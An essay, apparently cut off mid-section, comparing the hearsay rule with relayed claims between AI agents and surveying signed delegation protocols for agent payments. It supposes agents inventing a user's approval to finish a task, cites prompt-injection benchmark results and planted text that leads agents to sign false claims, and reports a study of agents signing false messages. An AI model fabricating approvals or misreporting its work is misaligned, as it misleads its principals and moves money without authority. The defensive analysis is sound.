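# Where the Hearsay Analogy Breaks Down for Messages Between AI Agents

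## What does the hearsay rule do, and why compare it with messages between AI agents?

In the law of evidence, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party later offers in court to prove that it is true. Courts in the United States exclude hearsay by default, largely because the person who made the statement is not there to answer questions about it. The rule is old and has many exceptions, and lawyers still disagree about how much of it is worth keeping.

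A similar problem comes up when AI agents work together. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as reading email, editing files or moving money. Often one agent, called the orchestrator, hands parts of a job to others, called subagents. An agent's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow. When one agent tells another "the user approved this", the message is a relayed claim, a report of what someone else said or decided. The receiving agent has to choose whether to act on that claim, usually without being able to see the user.

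Courts have dealt with second-hand statements for centuries and know fairly exactly what can go wrong with them, which is the main reason to try the comparison. It is much less clear whether the courtroom remedies would also work for software.

### The rule and the reasons behind it

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, govern trials in the federal courts. In the text that Indiana University publishes, Rule 801 defines a statement as anything that a person asserts in speech or in writing, or by a gesture, such as a nod, that is meant to assert something. The declarant is the person who made the statement. A statement is hearsay if the declarant did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true.

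Under that last condition, the same words can be hearsay when offered for one purpose and not for another. Suppose a passenger testifies that a mechanic told the driver, "Your brakes are failing." If the party questioning the passenger wants to prove that the brakes were failing, the mechanic's words are hearsay and the mechanic is the declarant. If the party only wants to prove that the driver was warned, they are not hearsay, because the driver was warned whether or not the mechanic was right.

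*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) includes the drafters' introductory note, which lists perception, memory and narration as factors in weighing any witness's testimony. The note cites a 1948 article on "hearsay dangers" by the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan. Lawyers usually add sincerity, which makes four dangers: the declarant may have misperceived the event, may remember it badly, may have described it in words that the listener misunderstands, or may be lying.

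A witness in court can fail in all of these ways too, so courts use three safeguards. The witness takes an oath, and lying under oath is the crime of perjury. The judge and jury watch the witness's demeanour for hesitation or evasion. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the witness, which addresses all four dangers most directly. The lawyer can ask how far the witness was standing from the car, when they wrote their account down, what they meant by "failing", and who is paying them. With hearsay, the lawyer can't put those questions to the person who made the original statement. The passenger can say whether the mechanic spoke, but doesn't know how closely the mechanic had looked at the brakes.

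Rule 802 therefore excludes hearsay unless a federal statute, the evidence rules or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise. Most exceptions are in Rules 803 and 804, and most rest on some reason to think that one or more of the dangers is smaller than usual. One example is the excited utterance, a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. The theory is that a person in shock has had no time to invent a story or to forget. Critics have long replied that shock also makes people see badly, so the exception may reduce one danger while increasing another.

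Business records have their own exception because routine encourages accuracy, the business itself depends on the records, and someone will probably notice an error. The exception covers a record that someone with knowledge made, or supplied the information for, at or near the time of the event, if the business kept the record in its regular course and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way the business prepared it makes it untrustworthy. An agent's log can store a mistaken message perfectly, in which case it proves only that an agent sent the message, even though the log looks at first like a business record.

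Under Rule 805, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if each part has its own exception. If a hospital record notes what a bystander shouted at the scene, the record needs one exception (for business records) and the shout needs another (for excited utterances). If the shout fits no exception, the accuracy of the record doesn't make it admissible.

A recent amendment changes part of Rule 801, which lists certain statements that do not count as hearsay even though they would otherwise fit the definition. One is a witness's own earlier statement that contradicts their current testimony. Under the old wording, such a statement qualified only if the witness had given it under penalty of perjury, at a proceeding such as a trial or in a deposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called this a "very limited exemption" and recommended widening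 it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment on 8 April, and it will take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress passes a law to stop it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, parties will be able to use all such statements as evidence of the facts, where before they could use many of them only to attack the witness's credibility.

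The new wording no longer requires the earlier statement to have been made under oath, but the declarant must still testify and be open to cross-examination about it. That suggests the rule-makers care most about being able to question the speaker, and less about the circumstances of the original statement. This is encouraging for a payment system, since a user who approved something an hour ago is often still reachable.

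### Dana and the $4,800 invoice

Dana lets an assistant agent pay invoices up to $500. The assistant delegates the work to an invoice agent, which tells a payment agent, "Dana approved $4,800." That amount exceeds the standing limit, so the payment is proper only if Dana approved it separately. The payment agent has had no contact with Dana, and its only evidence of that approval is the invoice agent's message.

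| Party | Part in the example | Nearest courtroom role |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Gives the approval, or never gave it | Declarant |
| Assistant agent | Deals with Dana and passes the work on | Go-between, an extra layer of hearsay |
| Invoice agent | Reports the approval | Witness who repeats what the declarant said |
| Payment agent | Decides whether to pay | Judge and jury |

The analogy is imperfect in a few ways. The invoice agent is a poor match for a witness because it has taken no oath, faces no questions and, as far as anyone can tell, never dealt with Dana itself. No party in the example acts as the opposing lawyer. The payment agent decides both whether to admit the evidence, which is the judge's job in a jury trial, and whether to believe it, which is the jury's.

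Dana's own position is also more complicated than the table suggests because of what lawyers call verbal acts, which are words that matter in law because someone said them. For example, "I accept your offer" can complete a contract, and a court does not ask whether the sentence was true. Such words fall outside the hearsay definition because nobody offers them to prove the truth of anything. The drafters' notes, hosted by the legal publisher Justia, give the underlying idea: "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one."

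If Dana looks at the invoice and writes "go ahead", that is a verbal act, meaning the words themselves give permission. A payment agent that received them directly from Dana would still need to check that Dana wrote them and which invoice they were about, but not whether Dana was remembering correctly. If the invoice agent writes "Dana approved $4,800", that is a report, and if it is false, there is no permission. But if the payment agent acts on the report, it sends the money just as it would with Dana's permission. A payment agent that doesn't distinguish the two in practice lets the invoice agent grant an approval that only Dana could grant.

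Strictly speaking, then, the hearsay problem in the example comes from the reports, not from Dana's words. A human bookkeeper who heard Dana say "go ahead" could testify to it without a hearsay objection, and the other side could cross-examine the bookkeeper about whether Dana really said it. Here the assistant would have dealt with Dana instead. If the invoice agent got its information from the assistant, the payment agent is relying on two successive reports, and by the reasoning behind Rule 805, it needs a reason to trust each one. Accurate copying by the invoice agent is not enough if the assistant misunderstood Dana.

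All four dangers have a plausible version in this chain:

- **Misperception:** the invoice agent reads $480 as $4,800.
- **Faulty memory:** the assistant carries over an approval that Dana gave for last month's bill.
- **Ambiguity:** Dana wrote "looks right", meaning that the figures added up, and the assistant took it as consent to pay.
- **Insincerity:** an agent reports an approval that nothing in its records supports, because the task cannot finish without one.

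"Insincerity" may not be the right word for a language model, which may produce a false sentence without anything that counts as an intention to deceive. This makes little difference to the payment agent, since the message is the same either way.

Another part of Rule 801 comes even closer to Dana's situation. An employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job is not hearsay when the other side in a lawsuit uses it against the employer. The court must consider the statement when it decides whether the employee had that role or authority, but the statement alone cannot establish the point. If that reasoning carried over, the payment agent could give the invoice agent's message some weight without treating it as sufficient proof that anyone's authority extended from $500 to $4,800. This is probably the most useful idea evidence law offers here, and it does not depend on excluding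 any statements.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have begun to publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recognises three types of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and individuals who build on its platform) and users. Other humans and AI agents may take part in a conversation without being principals. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands it must follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should note them but act on what its principals want.

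The constitution applies the same roles when Claude works with copies of itself. An orchestrator acts as operator or user for its subagents, so its instructions to them count as instructions from a principal. What the subagents send back counts as conversational input.

In the case of Dana's invoice, how the payment agent should treat the message "Dana approved $4,800" depends on how the agents are connected, even though the claim is equally well supported in every arrangement. If the payment agent called the invoice agent as a subagent, the message is returned output, and so counts as information. If the two agents are peers working for different parties, the invoice agent is a non-principal, and the payment agent need not follow its instructions. But if the invoice agent launched the payment agent and gives it its tasks, the invoice agent is a principal, and the payment agent should normally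 follow its instructions.

Anthropic offers some guidance for when the invoice agent is a principal. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so a claim to speak for someone important is not enough to prove it. Operators also cannot give users more trust than operators have. By the same reasoning, an assistant with authority over $500 cannot pass on authority over $4,800, though this extends the constitution's rule about operators and users to a chain of agents. Anthropic acknowledges that roles in these settings can be ambiguous and expects to provide more detailed guidance.

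OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks sources more formally, in a chain of command that runs from OpenAI's own fixed rules through system messages, developers and users down to default guidelines. Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text rank below all of these and have no authority. The model should ignore instructions from those sources unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. Dana could therefore give the invoice agent's messages authority by telling the payment agent to rely on them for approvals.

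In OpenAI's scheme, a message's authority depends on its label, which is set by the application and not by the model. The label "user" covers input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and a model that developers reach through OpenAI's programming interface cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. So the programmer who connects the invoice agent to the payment agent decides, perhaps without thinking about it, whether "Dana approved $4,800" arrives as a tool message with no authority or as a user message with the full authority of a user. Courts have no real equivalent, since a witness does not become a party to the case when a clerk puts the wrong name on a form.

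OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new structure, which rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" and picked out a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. In Dana's example, this means an assistant that may not pay $4,800 should not arrange for another agent to pay it. The note is less help to the payment agent, which receives the request and cannot tell whether the assistant was following the rule.

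Both companies mainly sort messages by who is entitled to give instructions. "Dana approved $4,800" is, in form, a claim of fact rather than an instruction, and whether the payment is authorised depends on whether the claim is true. Telling a model to treat the sentence as information is sound advice, but the payment agent must still decide how far to believe it, which is the question hearsay law is about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. The payment agent may therefore not know whether there is any other check before money leaves Dana's bank account.

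These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and the web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says something similar about Claude.

### The law would often not call it hearsay

An obvious objection to the comparison is that Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion and a declarant as a *person*, and the invoice agent is not a person. If Dana sued over the payment and someone offered the agent's message in court, then on a literal reading the message would not be a statement and so could not be hearsay, however unreliable it was. Any words of Dana's that it quoted would still be a person's words, but the sentence "Dana approved $4,800" would not be if the agent composed it.

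The rule-makers have been considering machine output separately. In late 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was taking public comment on a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, and the proposal was still on the agenda for the committee's May 2026 meeting (U.S. Courts, 2026). The Supreme Court's April 2026 order amends only Rule 801, so the changes due in December do not include Rule 707.

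The comparison therefore has to concern the reasons for the hearsay rule, not its legal application. A defender of the comparison can say that those reasons apply to some cases the legal definition excludes. A thermometer reading raises few of the worries that led courts to distrust second-hand statements, because a thermometer does not interpret what anyone said. An agent that reads Dana's messages, decides what they mean and writes a new sentence about them acts much more like a human go-between, and it can go wrong at the same points. This argument seems right, but it only supports borrowing the law's list of dangers, and perhaps its suspicion of speakers who vouch for their own authority.

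The comparison gives weaker support for adopting the hearsay rule's remedy, which is to exclude the statement. A court that excludes a dead mechanic's words loses that evidence for good, which is part of why the rule has so many exceptions. A payment agent that declines to rely on "Dana approved $4,800" may lose only the time it takes Dana to answer a message. If Dana's approval had come with a digital signature that the payment agent could check, that agent might not have needed the invoice agent's word at all.

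## Can a digital signature make the absent speaker verifiable?

Dana's software computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature would let the payment agent confirm what Dana said without trusting the agents that carried the message. Few deployed agents use signatures so far. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites an index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which checked who was calling.

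### How signing and checking work

Suppose Dana wants to sign the line "Pay invoice 2207, $4,800".

1. Her phone generates a key pair. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes to anyone who may need to check her signatures.
2. Software puts the message into one fixed form. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, and a single extra space would spoil the check. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, requires a standard format for this reason.
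3. The software runs the message through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing $4,800 to $4,801 produces an unrelated number.
4. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends the message and signature together.
5. The payment agent hashes the message it received and uses Dana's public key to test whether the signature fits.

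Dalugoda and Prakash both use a signature scheme called Ed25519, in which the check is a short equation. The private key is a large secret number *a*. The public key is *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a publicly known point on a particular curve. Multiplying *B* by *a* is easy, but no publicly known method can work back from *A* to *a* in a feasible time. To sign a message *M*, the software derives a one-time secret number *r* and computes *R* = *rB*. It then hashes *R*, *A* and *M* together to get a number *k*, and computes *S* = *r* + *ka*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*). The payment agent works out *k* for itself and tests whether

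*SB* = *R* + *kA*.

For the original message, the two sides are equal because (*r* + *ka*)*B* = *rB* + *k*(*aB*) = *R* + *kA*. If an agent along the way changes one character of *M*, the payment agent gets a different *k*. *S* still depends on the old *k*, so the equation fails. The agent that changed *M* would need Dana's private key to calculate a new *S*. Prakash altered one character of a signed token in each of 100 trials, and the software rejected all 100.

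A successful check shows that someone with Dana's private key signed exactly these characters. The payment agent must get Dana's public key from a source it trusts, such as her account setup. If it accepted the key from the invoice agent, that agent could substitute its own.

### A chain of permissions with a $500 limit

Instead of signing every small invoice, Dana can sign a delegation token that records what the assistant may do and within what limits. The assistant can then sign a second record that passes some of this authority to the invoice agent. Under the rule of attenuation, each step may keep or narrow the authority it received but never widen it.

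| Field | Dana's record for the assistant | The assistant's record for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Dana's | The assistant's |
| Who may act | The assistant, identified by its public key | The invoice agent, identified by its public key |
| What | Pay invoices from approved suppliers | Pay invoices from one printing company |
| Limit | $500 per invoice | $500 per invoice |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Noon today |
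| Further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, write the rule as a set of inequalities. A delegated token must cover the same action and the same resource as its parent, and must satisfy

*b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*,

where *b* is the budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, and the marked letters belong to the new token. Their budget counts calls to a tool, but the same inequality works for dollars. However long the chain gets, its last token can't exceed what Dana granted, and because *d* must fall at every step, the chain has to end.

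The invoice agent now asks the payment agent to pay $4,800. It signs the request and attaches both records. The payment agent checks Dana's record with Dana's public key, which it already holds. That record contains the assistant's public key, which the payment agent uses to check the assistant's record. The assistant's record contains the invoice agent's public key, which the payment agent uses to check the request. All three signatures are valid. The payment agent then confirms that neither record has expired or been revoked, and that the assistant's record grants no more authority than Dana's. It refuses to pay because $4,800 exceeds the $500 limit.

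Adding the sentence "Dana approved $4,800" to the request would make no difference, because the comparison uses only the numbers. If the assistant had written a $5,000 limit into its own record, its signature would be valid, but the payment agent would reject the record because its limit exceeded Dana's. If the assistant had changed the limit in Dana's record instead, Dana's signature would fail verification.

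Revocation is harder, because a signature stays mathematically valid after Dana changes her mind. If she cancels the assistant's permission at ten o'clock, the payment agent has to learn of it from another source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software checks every token in the chain for revocation, so cancelling the assistant's permission also stops the invoice agent. Prakash mostly avoids the problem by having tokens expire within an hour.

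A limit on each payment also doesn't stop an agent from making ten payments of $480, which add up to $4,800. Prakash's tokens set a ceiling but don't track how much an agent has already spent, and he leaves that to the surrounding software. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes a shared ledger that sets money aside before each payment. In its example, an agent proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same moment with only $5,000 left in its monthly allowance, and the ledger lets only one through.

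### A fresh approval for $4,800

If Dana does want to pay the $4,800, she signs a new record for this payment alone. It names invoice 2207, the printing company and its bank account, the amount, and an expiry time. It also contains a number that Dana's software will never use again, so nobody can use the same approval twice.

The assistant passes the record and its signature to the invoice agent, which passes them to the payment agent. The assistant and the invoice agent don't need to add signatures, because they aren't granting anything. The payment agent checks Dana's signature, compares every field with the payment it is about to make, and pays.

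Either agent could lose the record or hold it back until it expires, but neither could change it into an approval for $48,000, or for a different supplier, without invalidating the signature. If the assistant sends only a summary, such as "Dana is happy with the printing bill", the payment agent should act as if no approval had arrived.

The new approval doesn't change the standing $500 limit. Blackburn and colleagues describe a very similar case. Jane, a finance director, lets an agent pay approved vendors up to $5,000 at a time. The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, which needs approval from Jane and a second person. Both approve the same hash of the transaction, and the agent's own limit is still $5,000 for its next proposal. In another of their examples, someone changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, a common form of invoice fraud. The changed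 details produce a different hash, so the approval no longer applies.

### Four designs from 2026

Dana's example assumes that she signs with her own key and that the token has a field for money. The published designs differ on both points.

| Design | What the signatures cover, and whose keys make them | What a recipient can check offline | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) | A person's authorisation and each later delegation, all with the issuer's key | The whole record, given the issuer's public key, the session number and the time | Speed figures only |
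| Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) | An initial grant, then each delegation with the delegating agent's own key | Signatures, limits and expiry, once it has the public keys | 600 attempted attacks, plus speed |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap | Permission for a tool call, with the policy engine's key, and delegations with the delegating agent's key | Signatures and fixed limits, but not revocation or the remaining budget | Attack success on two benchmarks, plus speed |
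| Blackburn and colleagues' Provable Authority | Credentials tied to a hash of the exact transaction, with ChainIT's keys | Signatures, and revocation status up to a maximum age | None |

HDP is the simplest to check. The recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the main signature, the numbering of the delegations, each delegation's signature, the length of the chain and the session. None of these seven checks covers the amount. HDP has no field for a spending limit, so "up to $500" would go into a free-text description of what Dana intended. Dalugoda leaves it to the application to decide whether an action fits that description, so the $4,800 request could pass all seven checks. HDP would work better for the fresh approval, where the payment agent only has to compare the signed description with the invoice.

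HDP's use of a single key is a more serious weakness. In version 0.1, a signature on a delegation shows that the issuer recorded it, but not which agent made it. Agents must either ask the issuer to sign each delegation or hold the issuer's private key, and an agent with the key could write a new approval in Dana's name. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in version 0.2.

AIP already does this, and it comes closest to the chain in Dana's example. In Prakash's worked case, a person's system lets an orchestrator use search and email, with a budget of 500 cents for 30 minutes. The orchestrator passes on only search, with a budget of 100 cents, and must state a purpose. The search server checks the whole chain before answering. If it has never dealt with the person's system before, it may first have to fetch the public key from that system's web address, so the check is "offline" only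 once the server has the keys.

Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, including expired tokens, the wrong key and attempts to use a tool that nobody had delegated. AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token without AIP's delegation rules stopped four of the six kinds, but missed chains that were too long and delegations with no stated purpose. The repetitions add little to AIP's result, because the software applies fixed rules and rejects a repeated attack for the same reason each time. The tests are good evidence that the code does what its specification requires, but little evidence about what happens when an agent misuses a permission it really has, which Prakash places outside the protocol's scope.

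The speed results are more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt signatures. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and checking tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds of an average total of 2.7 seconds. The model took almost all the rest to produce its answers. Prakash ran everything on one machine, but even a much slower check would hardly be noticeable next to the model's response time.

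In AgentCap, a policy engine signs the original token. The engine is ordinary software that applies rules written by a developer. When an agent proposes a tool call that fits the rules, the engine issues a short-lived token, which a separate gateway checks before the call goes through. The sample banking policy allows one transfer within 30 seconds and requires the recipient to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, and not only in a document the agent has read. The policy has no dollar limit, but a developer could require the same of the amount, so that $4,800 would have to appear in something Dana wrote.

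Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 such attacks across banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack also fell, by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points.

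These are the strongest results for any of the four designs, because the attacks are meant to mislead a working model, not just to present bad tokens. But they measure AgentCap as a whole, and the signatures are only one part of it. Some attacks succeeded because the policy had left a field unlabelled or an argument unprotected, and a token issued under such a policy still has a valid signature.

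Provable Authority has the most complete account of a single payment. The software that sends the money rebuilds the transaction's hash from the instruction it is about to transmit, and goes ahead only if the hash matches the one in a single-use credential. It can rely on a stored copy of the revocation list if

current time − time of the copy ≤ the smaller of two limits,

one set by the risk of the payment and the other by the organisation's policy. A new supplier or a large amount requires a live check, so Dana's $4,800 payment might not be possible offline at all. This seems a sensible way to handle revocation, but the white paper describes the company's own product and reports no tests of it.

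### Signed payment mandates

Companies are building a commercial version of Dana's approval for online shopping. Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, specifies signed records called mandates for purchases by AI agents. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, describes these mandates as a record of what a user has authorised an agent to do. He warns that without a shared standard, companies will build incompatible payment systems with different ideas of what consent means. The payment agent would then be unable to check an approval in a format it doesn't support.

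Under AP2, the merchant first signs the contents and price of the basket. A checkout mandate then shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket. UCP also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature, so the mandate's signature covers the merchant's and neither side can change the price without detection.

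If the user is present, she sees the exact purchase and approves it, much as Dana approves the $4,800 invoice. If she will be away, she approves a mandate in advance that sets limits and names the agent's public key. The agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key and presents it with the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives the example of an agent allowed one hour to buy a particular pair of gold trainers from a particular shop. The merchant checks the purchase against every limit and must treat the check as failed if it doesn't recognise a limit.

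AP2 requires the user's consent screen to run on ordinary software, with no language model involved. Otherwise, a model could both write the request and approve it, which would defeat the purpose. The user can then sign with their own credential. But AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent ask for the user's consent and sign with the company's key. A merchant that accepts such a signature is relying on the company's word that the user agreed, which is closer to a bookkeeper testifying that Dana said "go ahead" than to a note in Dana's own hand.

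Merchants and payment companies can check the signatures and limits themselves once they have the right public keys. The specification reports no tests. Version 0.2 also leaves delegation between shopping agents for later, so it has no standard way to record that the assistant passed its permission to the invoice agent.

### When the hearsay question disappears

When Dana's signed approval reaches the payment agent intact, the payment agent doesn't have to trust any other agent's word for it. This holds even if the assistant has a terrible memory and the invoice agent would make false statements to finish its task. In the brakes example, the court had to rely on the passenger's hearing, memory and honesty to learn what the mechanic said. The payment agent has Dana's exact words and can confirm that they are hers. Those words are also a verbal act, because they grant permission rather than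 report something. The hearsay question therefore doesn't arise for this message, and this is the clearest case where the courtroom comparison fails.

A digital signature can show who made a statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. If a mechanic signed a note that said "Your brakes are failing," the note would still be hearsay if someone used it to prove that the brakes were failing. Similarly, if Dana signs the statement "All 40 boxes arrived," a payment agent can verify that she made the claim but not whether she counted the boxes.

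The signature also has to be Dana's. In HDP, AgentCap and one version of AP2, an issuer, a policy engine or a company signs instead, so the recipient can verify only what that party did. That may be enough for AgentCap, since the developer gave the policy engine the power to permit tool calls, but the payment agent still can't tell from such a signature whether Dana approved anything.

### The law separates authenticity from hearsay too

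A defender of the analogy can reply that courts already ask whether a document is genuine and, separately, whether anyone may use it to prove that its contents are true. Two federal rules that took effect in December 2017 make this distinction for electronic records.

Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under either rule, a qualified person can certify that the item is authentic, and usually doesn't have to come to court to do so. According to the committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), that person ordinarily authenticates copied data by comparing its hash with the original's. If the hashes match, the two are highly unlikely to differ.

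According to the notes, a certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object that the contents are hearsay. If prosecutors offer an exact copy of a defendant's hard drive, the defendant can challenge statements found on it and can also argue that someone else put them there. The figures in a spreadsheet may be wrong even when a certificate establishes which computer it came from.

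For a long time, one hearsay exception, Rule 803(16), admitted statements in any authentic document more than 20 years old, as if authenticity were enough. The committee observed that a document "does not magically become reliable" when it turns 20. It had tolerated the exception because lawyers seldom used it, but the exception began to seem dangerous as old electronic files accumulated. It now covers only documents prepared before 1998.

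In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules raised a similar worry, that a party might use Rule 902(13) to introduce an AI system's output without an expert to explain whether the system is reliable. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to such output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It has revised its proposed Rule 707, which would require proof of reliability, and plans to study the rule further. Its current proposal to amend Rule 902 concerns the records of Indian tribes and would not change the rules on certified electronic records.

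The defender's reply is largely right about legal doctrine. If Dana had signed a paper letter and two unreliable couriers had carried it to the bank, a court would reach the same result. It would ask whether the letter was genuine and then treat "pay this invoice" as an act of permission. A digital signature authenticates a message, and authentication was never part of the hearsay rule.

In practice, though, the two situations still differ. A court that accepts a certificate relies on a person's statement that the hashes matched, while the payment agent does the calculation itself. Matching hashes show that a copy is exact, but a signature also links the message to a key. The legal test for authenticity is fairly undemanding, since a document usually passes if a jury could reasonably find it genuine.

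The larger difference is that the designer of a payment system can decide in advance what evidence will exist, whereas courts have to work with whatever people happened to say or write before anyone expected a lawsuit. Dana's payment system can reject any payment over $500 that lacks her signature, so the payment agent never has to decide how much to trust the claim "Dana approved $4,800".

She would not want that rule for every payment. As Blackburn and colleagues point out, requiring a person to confirm everything an agent does would make delegation meaningless. For invoices under $500, the signatures show that the invoice agent was allowed to ask for the money, but the payment agent still has only the invoice agent's word that the printing company did the work and the bill is correct.

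## What does a valid signature leave unproved?

If the invoice agent signs the statement "All 40 boxes arrived, and invoice 2207 is correct", its signature is no better evidence of the delivery than Dana's would be.

When Dana signs an approval herself, her signature doesn't show that she understood what she was signing, that she still wants the payment, or that she meant the approval for the request the payment agent is now considering.

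### A valid signature on a false statement

An agent can sign a false statement even when its key is safe and its software works. Planted text in a delivery note may lead the invoice agent to conclude that 40 boxes arrived when only 12 did, and then to sign that conclusion. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that trusted software outside the model should sign whatever an agent releases. The paper acknowledges that if an attacker has steered the agent, this software will sign the attacker's text.

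Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, measured how often a receiving agent accepts false messages. Ghosh ran real software tests, web requests, file writes and human approvals, then built 926 messages about them, 712 of which contained a false claim or false proof. A receiver that checked only the signature on each message accepted 643 of the 712 (about 90%). Because a lying agent "signs its own lie", the signature was valid in most of these cases.

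In Ghosh's remedy, a service that the agent can't control logs the agent's tool calls, and separate software runs the important calls and reports their results itself. Each message carries the log entries that support its claims. The receiver marks every claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts a claim as proven if it rests only on the agent's own report. With this system, the receiver accepted 10 of the 712 false messages.

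Ghosh designed both the system and the test, so the 10 is weaker evidence than the 643. The system also handles only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent contacted a certain server, or that it wrote a certain file. All of these leave traces inside a computer system, whereas the arrival of 40 boxes leaves one only if someone in the warehouse scans them.

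A different proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), would have agents attach a compact mathematical proof that an action meets a formal specification. Such a proof could show that a payment is within Dana's limit, but it couldn't show what was delivered either.

The invoice agent's signature is still useful. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), signing a record doesn't prove that the action happened, but it commits the signer to the record's accuracy. If only 12 boxes came, Dana can show whose key signed the claim that there were 40.

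### What Dana saw when she signed

Dana's phone might display "Printing company, $4,800" while her key signs a record that names a different bank account. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats in version 0.2 of AP2, Google's payment protocol, including mismatches of this kind.

They also show that a user can sign the wrong thing even when the screen hides nothing. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. Misleading information from the merchant and a badly configured agent produce a permission to spend up to $80, with no restriction on who receives the money. The consent screen presents the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, the user approves it, and all the signatures are valid. AP2 keeps language models out of the consent screen, but an agent had prepared the terms it displayed.

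Aviv and colleagues recommend that the consent software show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction, refuse terms that exceed the user's stated limit, and sign only what it displayed. They tested their attacks on a system they built themselves, because no complete public AP2 deployment was available.

Contract law usually holds people to documents they signed, even if they didn't read them, with exceptions such as when someone tricked the signer about what the document was. A payment agent could work similarly. It doesn't need evidence of how carefully Dana read the screen, provided the screen wasn't misleading. If Dana were instead reporting that the boxes had arrived, her understanding would matter a great deal, since she might have meant only that a delivery van had come.

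### Old approvals and replay

Dana approves the $4,800 at nine o'clock, and at eleven she learns that the printing company has sent the wrong boxes. Unless she revokes the approval or it expires, the payment agent will still find it valid. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) discusses a very similar case, in which someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The paper's software ties each approval to the state of the company's records when it was given, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval without anyone having to cancel it.

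Factual claims go out of date too, and this was the problem with all 10 false messages that Ghosh's system accepted. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. The evidence was genuine each time, but it showed only that something had once happened. A lawyer could deal with this in cross-examination by asking whether anything had changed since then.

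Replay means sending a genuine signed message again, at a time or for a purpose its author did not intend. After the payment agent has paid invoice 2207, the invoice agent might send Dana's approval a second time, and the signature would still be valid. This can happen without any dishonesty, because agent software often retries a request when the reply is slow.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied replay in the first version of AP2, which did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. They placed a checkpoint in front of the payment system. It computes

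*H* = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

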